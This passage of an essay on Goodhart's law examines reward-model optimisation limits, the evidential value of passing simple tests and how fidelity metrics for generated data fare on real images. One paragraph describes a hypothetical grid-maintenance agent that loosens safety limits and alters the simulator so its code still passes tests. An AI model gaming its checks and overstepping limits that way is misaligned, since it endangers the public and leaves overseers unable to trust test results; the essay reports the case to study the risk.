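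Researchers often measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised outputs from the original ones. Choosing the best of *n* outputs gives a divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.8 nats for *n* = 5 and 3.6 nats for *n* = 100. In early work on models such as GPT-3, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Choosing the best of *n* would take about 60,000 outputs to reach 10 nats. The 10-nat figure applies only to the tasks and metrics of that time, but it shows that optimisation can go far beyond what simple selection reaches before the true objective begins to fall.

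The limit also depends on how much the metric's designers know about the goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study reward models, which are metrics that learn from comparisons of which of two responses is better. Their theory assumes that the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the designers have *M* comparisons and optimise by at most *K* nats, the expected gain over the average response is at most

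σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *p* is the chance that a given response is relevant to the user's prompt. The reason is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the designers know nothing about the others. Even the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 ln *N*) above average. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't increase this ceiling. More data does increase it, but slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

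Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large language model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable quality, one based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, and one based on the square root of *M* explained 80.3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It did not test whether the same holds for human judgements.

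In this theory, optimisation beyond the limit is useless but not necessarily harmful. Whether it does harm depends largely on how the metric's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimisation is more likely to be counterproductive if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

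Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. If both are normally distributed, the average value of the goal among candidates that score above a high threshold *m* is about

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the goal rises by two thirds of a point for every point on the metric, however high the scores go. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, even though the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero. The factor can be negative, for example with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5. But metric and goal are then negatively correlated from the start, so an ordinary set of cases with known answers would expose the problem.

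The outcome is worse in Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, where the goal averages 1 before selection, the errors have a heavy tail, and very large errors occur almost only when the goal is close to 0. Strong selection then brings the goal down to almost zero. They find that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, but they compare different tails at the same threshold, which is harder to reach when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears if the user instead keeps the same share of candidates. For example, keeping the top 1 in 10,000 leaves an average goal of about 1/10,000 whatever the tail. The finding therefore need not contradict the usual advice to be wary of heavy tails.

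Simple tests can give some warning of extreme errors. A team that saw the density metric reach 200 in the two-sphere test would have had good reason not to optimise it, even without knowing how badly outliers distort it on real photographs.

These theories treat optimisation as a choice among outputs, but a capable agent can also change its surroundings. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent that acted at random would probably do little damage,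 because it would rarely get a software change accepted.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimising a metric with very little information about the true goal can still be better than not optimising at all, if the optimisation is weak enough. The proof shows only that some such metric exists, not that a particular one is safe or that its users know when to stop.

They also argue that fixing flaws one by one will not make strong optimisation safe. Designers can repair any flaw they have found, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A list of simple tests cannot cover them all either. Their proof gives a minimum amount of information that a metric must contain about the true goal for a highly capable agent to optimise it safely. The main version of the proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

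The size of this minimum depends on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, suppose that 1% of the outcomes an agent could bring about are safe, that the agent should reach a safe one at least half the time, and that any particular outcome is possible in only one environment in a billion. The minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a lot of information about human preferences but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they assume that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. But in their formula, the minimum depends on the information needed to find a safe outcome, which is far less than the information needed to describe one fully, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

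## What does passing simple tests show?

A metric passes a simple test when it gives the right answer on data chosen because the right answer was easy to know. Many people think a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

Dijkstra (1969) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that testing can be used to show that a program has bugs, "but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will only perform a tiny share of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so they all have to be right. Testers who only compare inputs with outputs can miss whole classes of inputs on which the circuit fails, so Dijkstra concluded that they also have to look at how it works inside.

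The rule has exceptions, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If a program has few possible inputs, testers can try them all. They can also prove that the program treats a whole class of inputs alike, then test one input from that class. Such proofs sometimes exist for metrics too. Improved precision depends only on how distances rank by length, so it stays the same if someone moves, rotates or uniformly enlarges both data sets together. One correct score therefore covers all those versions of the data. But no such proof extends a correct result from two dimensions to 64, or from a bell curve to a table of patient records.

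Machine-learning researchers have a similar saying about MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which many of them first test an algorithm. Xiao (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, quotes it as "If it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all", with the reply that an algorithm that does work there may still fail elsewhere. Fashion-MNIST is a harder replacement with pictures of clothes in the same format. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced it in a paper that tested the same classifiers on both collections, and some of the results fit the saying and the reply. A naive Bayes classifier got only about 52% of the digits and 51% of the clothes right. One version of a support vector machine was more accurate than a decision tree on digits (89.8% to 87.3%) but less accurate on clothes (67.8% to 79.8%).

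### How much a pass is worth

Whether a pass really counts for less than a failure depends on how often good and bad metrics pass. Suppose again that half of all metrics are reliable on the data at hand, and that a reliable metric passes a certain test 90% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time. Out of 200 metrics, 90 reliable ones and 40 unreliable ones pass, so

P(reliable | passed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

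The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, compared with 6 for a failure on the same test. In the next table, the pass rate of reliable metrics stays at 90% while the pass rate of unreliable ones varies.

| Chance that an unreliable metric passes | Probability of reliability after a pass, if it was 0.2 before | If it was 0.5 before |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.56 |
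| 40% | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A pass is no evidence that a metric is reliable if unreliable metrics pass as often as reliable ones, and very strong evidence if unreliable metrics hardly ever pass. A pass can even be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose reliable metrics pass a test 60% of the time and unreliable ones pass it 5% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.05 = 12 in favor of the metric being reliable, while a failure has a ratio of 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, in favor of it being unreliable. In general, a pass is the stronger evidence when the pass rate of reliable metrics is closer to 50% than the pass rate of unreliable ones.

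Dijkstra's rule makes sense for software because a correct program passes every sound test. A single failure therefore proves a program incorrect, while passes can't prove it correct unless the tests cover every input. Metrics are different because a reliable metric may fail some tests.

Some of the checks by Räisä and colleagues are so easy that passing them means little. All six fidelity metrics pass three of the checks of purpose, so those passes don't help anyone choose among the six. Only one of precision cover's four passes sets it apart from any of the other metrics. Passing the check with the two spheres is more informative, because four of the six fail it.

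### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have revealed a claim's flaws, had there been any. On her account, data support a claim only if they agree with it and probably would not have agreed so well if it were false. She uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for cases where the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement.

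One of her examples is a Duke University model meant to predict how cancer patients would respond to different chemotherapies. More than 100 patients signed up for clinical trials based on it. The usual way to check such a model is to hold back part of the data and see how well the model predicts it. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers kept only the samples that fitted the model best in this check, discarding more than half. Almost any model would pass such a test. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the training and test data separate, the model predicted no better than chance.

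If the claim is that a metric's scores are reliable on patient records, severity looks a lot like the likelihood ratio, because both depend on how often an unreliable metric would pass. But a single pass rate for all unreliable metrics can hide a flaw that the test never catches. For example, say 50% of metrics are reliable, 30% ignore differences between averages, and 20% are useless when there are outliers. A test with shifted distributions and no outliers catches all the metrics that ignore averages but none that can't handle outliers. Unreliable metrics therefore pass 40% of the time, and a pass raises the probability of reliability from 0.5 to 0.69, as before. A pass also rules out that the metric ignores averages. But the probability that it can't handle outliers rises from 0.20 to 0.31, and repeating the test would not lower it. The metric has passed a severe test of whether it detects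 shifts, but its handling of outliers hasn't been tested.

Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, makes a related objection to Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios used to test hypotheses. In her example, someone sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. The white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But one swan does very little to show that the share is 90% rather than, say, 30%. Bayesians can avoid this mistake by giving each possible flaw its own probability, as in the example with outliers. Mayo accepts that her objection applies only to Bayes factor tests, not to all Bayesian inference.

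She also objects that Bayes factors don't account for how people selected their tests. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a metric and reports only one that it passed. If an unreliable metric passes each test 40% of the time, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, so the report is almost no evidence that the metric is reliable. Bayesians who know about the selection would agree, because they have learned only that the metric passed at least one of the five tests.

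The disagreement is about cases where every result is public. Suppose a developer keeps adding tests until the share of passes looks good, then publishes every result. The Bayes factor is the same as if the developer had planned the number of tests from the start. Mayo thinks the stopping rule still matters, because it affects how often a bad metric would end up looking good. Hidden tests are usually a bigger worry for someone reading a paper about a new metric, and both sides would want to know how many there were.

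### Thermometers that agree at 0 and 100

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, a history of how scientists learned to measure heat, has an example of a pass that was no evidence at all. Take a thermometer made by marking the height of a liquid at the freezing and boiling points of water, and dividing the distance between the two marks into 100 equal parts. If *h*(*T*) is the height of the liquid at temperature *T*, then

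reading = 100 × (*h*(*T*) − *h*(0)) / (*h*(100) − *h*(0)).

This formula gives 0 at 0 °C and 100 at 100 °C for any liquid. A thermometer will therefore always pass a test at those two temperatures, even if it is badly wrong everywhere in between. Lecture notes from NYU, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce Chang's comparison of three liquids.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
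| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads only 26. The two liquids expand unevenly and in different ways, and water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C.

At most one of the three can be right in the middle of the scale, but the comparison doesn't show which. To find out how evenly a liquid expands, people would need a thermometer they already trusted. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) explains that the modern answer relies on theory. An ideal gas has a simple linear relationship with absolute temperature, so scientists can treat gas thermometers as the better approximation.

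A fidelity metric should give 0 to a generator with no realistic samples and 1 to a perfect one. Suppose one metric does this, and a second metric is its square. Both give the correct scores in these two cases, but a generator that scores 0.5 on the first metric scores 0.25 on the second. A hospital that accepts any generator scoring above 0.4 would accept this generator under the first metric and reject it under the second.

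Unlike the thermometers, metrics for generated data often fail at their fixed points, so a pass there is some evidence in their favour. But a pass doesn't show what a score of 0.5 means. Testers also need cases between the fixed points where the answer is known, such as the overlapping cubes, where fidelity should be 0.2.

### Simulated data that gave away the answer

Causal discovery algorithms estimate from data which variables cause which. Researchers rarely know the right answer for real data, so they simulate data from a known causal graph and count how many of its arrows an algorithm recovers. By 2021, algorithms such as NOTEARS and GOLEM were doing very well on these tests.

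Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a simple reason why. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some random noise. If *B* = *wA* + noise, then

variance of *B* = *w*² × variance of *A* + variance of the noise.

If *w* is greater than 1 or less than −1, the effect always varies more than its cause. The weights in the simulations were between 0.5 and 2 in size, so this was true of two thirds of them. For the others, the noise often added enough variance that the effect still varied more than its cause. The variance builds up over several steps. The table shows a chain in which *A* causes *B*, *B* causes *C*, and *C* causes *D*. Every weight is 1.5 and the noise always has a variance of 1.

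| Variable | Variance | Correlation with its cause |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1.0 | – |
| *B* | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| *C* | 8.3 | 0.94 |
| *D* | 19.7 | 0.97 |

Sorting the variables by variance is enough to recover the causal order here. Reisach and colleagues measured how well this works in general by calculating the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. That share averaged more than 94% in their simulations. In a real data set on protein signalling it was 57%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

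They then built a deliberately naive method, which sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which of the earlier ones affect each later one. It did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, which removes this clue, NOTEARS and the usual version of GOLEM did far worse.

This matters because variance depends on the units. Switching a distance from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so an algorithm that relies on variance might reverse an arrow just because the units changed. Reisach and colleagues can't say how often real data contain the same clue, since this requires knowing the true causes, and they looked closely at only one real data set. But the naive method shows that an algorithm could do very well on the simulations and still be unable to learn much about causes when the units are arbitrary.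 The high scores were therefore weak evidence that the algorithms would work on real data.

Rescaling the variables is not a complete solution either, because removing one clue from a simulated test can leave others. The correlations in the table also rise along the chain, and rescaling doesn't change them. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this pattern can guess a chain's direction correctly more often than chance, even after rescaling.

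### How to design a test worth passing

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments, like psychological tests, and argues that their scores can support wider conclusions if researchers explicitly consider the conditions under which such inferences are valid. Drawing wider conclusions from simple tests of metrics also requires considering these kinds of conditions.

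Most importantly, bad metrics have to fail. The easiest way to find out is to invent a bad metric and run the test on it, much as software testers do with mutants. For example, one could define

fidelity = e^(−distance between the average real point and the average generated point).

This metric is useless, because it gives a perfect score to a generator that produces the average patient a thousand times. But the metric should easily pass the check of purpose with two shifted normal distributions, so passing that check is weak evidence that any other metric is good. It would fail the check with two spheres, since spheres with the same centre have the same average. Reisach and colleagues similarly recommend that every comparison of causal discovery algorithms include the naive method of sorting by variance.

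The test should also be difficult in the same ways as the real data. A hospital could count the columns and outliers in its own table, check how strongly the columns are correlated, and simulate data with the same features, rather than start from a list of standard distributions. It could also split the real table at random into two halves and treat one half as generated data. A good metric should give this half an almost perfect score, and the score should fall if someone removes a group of patients or shifts one column. This test keeps most of the complexity of real data and has a known answer. But the damage is artificial, and a real generator may make mistakes that nobody thought to add.

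A pass also counts for less if the developers designed the metric around the test. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed created symmetric precision and recall to fix the problem with the two spheres. Both metrics pass that check, but each fails nine of the 14 checks of purpose. Passing still shows that the repair works, which is useful to someone whose data resemble spheres. Mayo also allows that people can sometimes use the same data to arrive at a claim and test it severely. But the sphere test was unlikely to reveal other flaws, so passing it is poor evidence that the metrics are good in general. Developers can get better evidence by holding back some tests until the design is final, ideally tests that someone else wrote.

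Pass marks raise the same problem. A near miss like Clipped Coverage's 0.947 may deserve a pass, but if people can lower the mark after seeing the score, a bad metric that narrowly fails is likely to pass too. Räisä and colleagues avoided this by writing their criteria into code. Announcing criteria in advance may not help much if people can later depart from them, a problem that *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) raises about scientific studies in general. A sensible compromise is to report the result under the original criterion before arguing for a different one.

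The tests have to cover all the difficulties that users expect in their data. Dijkstra pointed out that if a program has *N* parts and each is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability only about *p*^*N*. The same applies to a metric that has to handle many difficulties at once. If there are 14 and the metric handles each with an independent probability of 95%, it handles all of them with probability 0.95^14, or about 49%. Difficulties can also interact, and 14 of them form 91 pairs. Testing every combination is impractical, but a hospital whose table has both outliers and many columns can at least test the metric on data with both.

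Finally, a metric should keep working as the test gets harder. Dijkstra warned that people far too readily assume that what works on a small scale will work at a thousand times that scale. Recording only passes and failures can hide a steady decline, as it can in the check with one wrong column. The table compares the 36 that the wrong column adds to the squared distance with the usual variation between pairs of rows.

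| Number of correct columns | Standard deviation of the squared distance over them | Added distance divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 11.3 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 22.6 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 45.3 | 0.8 |

With 4 or 16 columns, the error stands out, and a metric based on these distances has a good chance of detecting it. But the ratio falls steadily, so a tester tracking it could anticipate trouble well before testing 256 columns. Testers should report how a score changes as the test gets harder, and continue up to the size of the real data if they can. If they have to stop earlier, they need a reason to think the trend will continue, as there is here.

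### When a test suite becomes a target

Räisä and colleagues published the code for their checks, and they want researchers to evaluate new metrics on a wide range of them. This makes it harder for developers to report only the tests that suit them, but it also lets them adjust a metric until it passes.

Even honest trial and error can make a pass much less informative. Suppose a reliable metric passes all the tests in a suite 90% of the time and an unreliable one passes them 5% of the time. A pass on the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the probability that the metric is reliable from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose instead that a developer tries 20 versions of a metric and publishes one that passes. If all the versions are unreliable and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/0.64, or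 about 1.6, and the probability rises from 0.5 to at most 0.61. In practice, versions of the same metric tend to pass and fail together, which makes a lucky pass less likely. But developers who can see why a version failed can adjust the next one to pass, even if it is still unreliable.

Some changes improve the result without improving the metric. Suppose a metric ranks generators well, but its scores only run from 0.2 for the worst to 0.8 for the best, so it fails the checks of bounds. The developer can fix this by replacing each score *s* with

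*s*⁴ / (*s*⁴ + (1 − *s*)⁴).

This turns 0.2 into 0.004 and 0.8 into 0.996, so the metric now passes. The formula leaves the ranking unchanged, so the new scores contain no more information about the data than the old ones. They may even mislead people more, since a mediocre 0.6 becomes 0.84. As with the thermometers, getting both ends right doesn't make the middle of the scale correct.

Other changes made to pass a test are real improvements. If a metric fails because one outlier gets a huge ball, a developer can limit the size of all balls or write a rule that ignores the most distant point. Both changes may pass a check with one outlier, but only limiting the balls is likely to help with a collection like CIFAR-10, which has many outliers. Testers can tell the two kinds of change apart by using five outliers instead of one, putting them in different places, or changing the number of dimensions.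 A program can generate new versions of each check at random, so developers know what kind of difficulty to expect but not the exact data. A metric that passes most of the new versions can probably handle that kind of difficulty.

A popular test suite can also settle a disputed question by accident. One such question is whether invented clusters should lower a diversity score, as Salvy and colleagues think. If journals expected every new metric to pass the existing check, developers would have a reason to abandon that view even where it suits the user better. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes a similar point about programs, which can meet their specification and still have bugs because the specification is wrong.

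Keeping part of the suite secret makes it harder to design a metric around particular checks, but a developer can still pass by luck after repeated attempts. A developer who submits 20 versions to a secret suite, and learns only whether each one passed, has the same 64% chance of a lucky pass as with a public suite. The organisers would have to limit the number of submissions, publish how many each developer made, or write new tests for every round.

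## Do results on simple tests predict results on real data?

People can check whether metrics that fail on simple data also fail on real data if they know the right answer for both. For real data, they can get that answer by damaging the data in a known way or by asking human judges how good each output is.

### The same tests on bell curves and photographs

Salvy and colleagues ran three tests of fidelity metrics on points from normal distributions, then repeated them on photographs from CIFAR-10. They split 50,000 photographs into two halves and treated one as real data and the other as generated data. Because both halves come from the same collection, a metric should give the undamaged "generated" half a perfect score. A neural network turned each photograph into a point in 1,024 dimensions, compared with 32 for the artificial points.

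- Bad samples: noise replaces a growing share of the generated data. Fidelity should fall in proportion.
- Dropped classes: samples from one class gradually replace the generated samples from all the others. Every sample is still realistic, so fidelity should stay high.
- Matched outliers: noise replaces the same share of both data sets. They still match, so fidelity should stay high.

The tests covered seven older metrics. Six are the fidelity metrics that Räisä and colleagues checked. The seventh, topological precision, estimates the region of the real data by placing a smooth bump, rather than a ball, around each point. Räisä and colleagues left it out because it took more than 30 minutes to run on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in two dimensions.

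In each cell of the table, the verdict on normal distributions comes first and the verdict on photographs second.

| Fidelity metric | Bad samples | Dropped classes | Matched outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved precision | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| Density | pass, pass | pass, pass | pass, pass |
| Symmetric precision | pass, pass | fail, fail | fail, pass |
| Integrated α-precision | pass, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail |
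| Topological precision | pass, fail | fail, pass | fail, fail |
| Probabilistic precision | pass, pass | pass, pass | fail, fail |
| Precision cover | fail, fail | fail, fail | pass, pass |

Of the 10 failures on normal distributions, 6 recurred on photographs, while 2 of the 11 passes became failures. The failure rate on photographs was therefore 60% after a failure on normal distributions and 18% after a pass, compared with 38% (8 of 21) overall.

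These counts give rough likelihood ratios. Of the 8 failures on photographs, 6 (75%) had also been failures on the simple version, compared with 4 of the 13 passes (31%). A simple failure is therefore about 2.4 times (0.75/0.31) as probable if the metric fails on photographs as it is if the metric passes. A simple pass is about 2.8 times (0.69/0.25) as probable if the metric passes on photographs as it is if the metric fails. Both results are useful but weak evidence, and the data give no reason to think that a pass counts for less than a failure.

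The sample is too small to say much more. Even if results on simple tests had no connection with results on photographs, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Two of the failures on photographs, by integrated α-precision and precision cover on bad samples, are debatable because Salvy and colleagues describe them as slight deviations. If they count as passes, 5 of the 10 failures on simple tests recur on photographs, and 1 of the 11 passes becomes a failure.

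The 21 pairs of verdicts are not independent either. Symmetric precision is the lower of improved precision and a second score, so a flaw in improved precision can appear in two rows of the table. Both metrics failed the matched-outlier test on normal distributions and passed it on photographs, but this may be one result counted twice.

The simple tests were better at predicting which metrics would do well overall on real data than at predicting the result of each individual test. Density passed all three tests on both simple and real data, while integrated α-precision, topological precision and precision cover passed only one test on each. When the metrics are ranked by number of passes, the rank correlation between the two kinds of data is 0.85, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

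### Why some results carried over

Some results had to carry over from simple tests to real data because they follow from a metric's formula. Most of these metrics are averages over the generated samples. If the original samples average 1 and a share *x* of them is replaced by bad samples that score 0, the average falls to 1 − *x*, whether the data are draws from a normal distribution or photographs.

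Density was also almost certain to pass the test with matched outliers. Its expected value is 1 whenever both data sets follow the same distribution, and adding the same kind of noise to both keeps their distributions identical. Density's two passes are therefore not evidence that it can handle outliers. Excluding density lowers the likelihood ratio for a simple failure from 2.4 to 1.9.

Other results depend on how the points are arranged. Improved precision failed with matched outliers on normal distributions, where the outliers were typically about ten times as far from the centre as ordinary points and scattered in all directions. It passed the version with photographs, where the outliers were pictures of random noise. These pictures look much alike, so the neural network may place them close together, where the balls around them are small and cover each other. If so, improved precision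 passed because these outliers were milder, and it could still fail on a collection with many different odd pictures.

### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues designed the tests to compare older metrics with two of their own. Clipped Density passed all three tests on both kinds of data, but they had built it with these problems in mind. It makes two changes to density. It first limits the size of the balls:

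radius of a ball = the smaller of the distance to the *k*-th nearest real neighbour and the median of these distances over all real points.

An isolated point therefore never gets a larger ball than a typical point. The metric then limits what each generated sample can contribute:

raw score = average over generated samples of the smaller of (number of balls containing the sample) / *k* and 1.

Finally, Clipped Density divides the raw score by the score that real data would get, and caps the result at 1. On CIFAR-10, for example, the generator PFGM++ has a raw score of 0.15. Real photographs score about 0.38, because the smaller balls leave many of them uncovered too, so the Clipped Density of PFGM++ is 0.39.

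Clipped Coverage keeps the balls at full size so that each contains the same number of real points. Its raw score counts up to *k* generated samples in each ball and divides by *k*. This score doesn't fall in proportion to the share of bad samples. With *k* = 5 and large data sets of equal size, a perfect generator gets 0.75 on average. Replacing half its samples with noise only lowers the raw score to 0.47, because many balls contained more than five samples and could lose the extra ones without lowering the score. Salvy and colleagues calculate in advance how the raw score changes with the share of bad samples, and use this to convert 0.75 to 1 and 0.47 to 0.5.

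The tests by Salvy and colleagues still missed one kind of behaviour. In those tests, Clipped Density stayed close to 1 before the final cap whenever the generated data matched the real data. But on ImageNet, the uncapped score would be about 1.6 for a version of the image generator DiT-XL-2 that uses guidance, a technique that steers it toward typical pictures. They explain that this generator avoids unusual pictures, so more of its samples land where real ones are dense. The cap reduces its score to a perfect 1.00, which is defensible for fidelity but does not mean that the generated pictures match the whole collection.

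### The metric with the best record failed on real generators

Density had the best record of the seven older metrics, and Naeem and colleagues had presented it, along with coverage, as a solution to several problems, including outliers. But when Salvy and colleagues scored 13 CIFAR-10 generators, density ranked RESFLOW first with 2.47, while Clipped Density gave it 0.00.

One simple test had already shown a flaw in density, a measure of fidelity. The test used 25,000 points in 32 dimensions and moved the generated data past the real data, from −1 to 1 in every dimension. The real data had one outlier at 3 in every dimension. Fidelity should fall equally whichever way the generated data move away from the real data, but density fell less when they moved towards the outlier.

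The outlier is about 17 away from the centre of the real data, and its ball has a radius of about 14.5. Once the generated data have moved by 1 in every dimension towards the outlier, around 97% of them lie inside that ball. A ball that contains every generated sample adds 1/*k* to density, which is 0.2 for *k* = 5. The outlier should therefore raise density by almost 0.2 when the generated data move towards it, and have no effect when they move the opposite way. The effect on improved precision is much larger, because that metric counts nearly all of those samples as fully realistic.

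Density's results on simple outlier tests were therefore mixed. It passed the test with matched outliers, which it could hardly have failed. With one outlier, it also passed Räisä and colleagues' purpose check, because a curve can be off by 0.2 and still have roughly the right shape. It failed the stricter bounds check with the same outlier when Salvy and colleagues reran the code, and it failed their test with moving data. A user who looked only at the passes would have been badly misled about CIFAR-10.

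The simple test predicted the cause of the failure, but not its size. Salvy and colleagues highlight four unusual photographs whose balls each contain more than 10,000 of RESFLOW's 50,000 samples. One shows a nearly uniform grey ship and another a cat on an object of a similar colour. Each ball can add at most 0.2 to density, so these four account for at most 0.8 of the total density of 2.47. The rest must come from other large balls, including 148 that contain between 1,001 and 10,000 samples each.

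Computing coverage would have revealed the problem. Of the 50,000 balls around real photographs, 48,373 contain no sample from RESFLOW, so coverage is about 0.03. Anyone who computed both of Naeem and colleagues' metrics would have seen a fidelity score far above a perfect generator's and a diversity score close to zero. That combination should make people look at the pictures, although a generator could in principle get such scores by producing one excellent picture over and over.

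### The same flaw in four collections

Density uses the same formula for every collection, so its problem with outliers is always present. To see how often this problem changes the ranking of generators, we can compare density with Clipped Density on the four collections for which Salvy and colleagues publish both. The table shows rank correlations calculated from their scores.

| Collection | Generators | Rank correlation between density and Clipped Density |
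|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 9 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.89 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 9 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.53 |

The two metrics rank face generators almost identically, but their rankings of CIFAR-10 generators are closer to opposite. This difference depends largely on which generators are included. Five of the 13 CIFAR-10 generators have a Clipped Density of 0.01 or less, so almost none of their samples are close to real photographs. Among the other eight, the rank correlation between the two metrics is 0.87.

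This fits the large-ball explanation, since a generator with realistic samples gets most of its density from ordinary balls and relatively little from those around outliers. Someone who compared only fairly good generators could use density for years without noticing the problem, then get an absurd result when evaluating a bad one.

Density and Clipped Density could agree and both be wrong. On faces, where the two agree most, Salvy and colleagues found no significant correlation between their scores and human judgement. The comparison shows where the problem with outliers affects the ranking, but it doesn't measure how good the ranking is.

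Simple examples exposed two real flaws in density, but only its sensitivity to outliers had much effect on the published rankings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, limiting the size of the balls, which outliers can make too large, is enough to bring RESFLOW down to 0.00. The other flaw appeared in the example with three generated points, where good samples scored more than 1 and hid a bad one. Capping each sample's score after limiting the balls lowers many of the numbers but barely changes the order of the generators on either dataset.

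### Damaged patient records

*OmniSynth* (Zhu, Doremus and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics for synthetic health data by damaging two real tables. One was a small, complete table of diabetes data, with 768 rows and only numbers. The other was a larger table of emergency department admissions, with both numbers and categories. The study repeated each kind of damage 100 times at each sample size. An undamaged copy should get a near-perfect fidelity score, and the score should fall as the damage increases.

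The overall fidelity score changed as expected on both tables when more noise was added. But one component, which compares correlations between pairs of columns, hardly fell when the relationships between columns were deliberately changed. This failure appeared in both tables, so a hospital that had tested the metric only on the small table would have been right to worry about the larger one.

In the small table, privacy scores rose as more values went missing at random, but in the larger table this did not happen consistently across sample sizes. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the scores with an independent judgement of real generators, so their results show how the metrics respond to known damage, but not how well the metrics would rank synthetic tables that a hospital might use.

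### Do damaged texts rank metrics as people do?

For text, researchers can compare simple tests with human ratings on a larger scale. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) studied metrics that score a text by comparing it with a reference, such as a human translation. They had a language model rewrite the references at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase with the same meaning to severe fabrication. More damaged texts should score lower.

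They first measured how well each metric's scores matched the damage levels, then how well the same metric's scores matched human ratings of texts that real systems had produced. The "meta-correlation" is the rank correlation between these two sets of results. It is high if the metrics that detect the damage best also agree best with human ratings.

The study covered seven metrics, most well known in translation research, each in several versions. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with the reference, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained on human ratings. The table gives the meta-correlations for two of the three language models that produced the damage.

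| Task | Llama 4 Scout, with examples in the prompt | Qwen 3, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Slovak | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA) | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Summarising news | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Translating Czech into Ukrainian | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Translating English into Czech | 0.28 | 0.29 |
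| Translating English into Icelandic | 0.30 | 0.27 |

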